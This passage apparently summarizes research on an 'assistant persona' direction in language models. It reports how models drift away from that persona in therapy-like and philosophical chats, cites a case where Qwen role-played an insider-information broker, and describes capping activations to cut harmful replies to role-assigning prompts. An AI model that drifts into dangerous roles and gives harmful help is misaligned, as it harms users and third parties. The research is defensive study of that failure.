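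The models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position well but not its change from the previous reply, so the movement was more a response to what the user had just written than a steady drift. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider information and returned to the assistant's range after a series of ordinary how-to questions. This fits the finding by Luz de Araujo and colleagues that fictional characters faded faster when users asked for practical help.

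To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position along this direction and pushed the model's activity back up whenever it fell below that minimum. This cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' overall performance on four standard tests. The method keeps a model near its default assistant character, so it would not help the model stay in character as a vampire or a questioning tutor.
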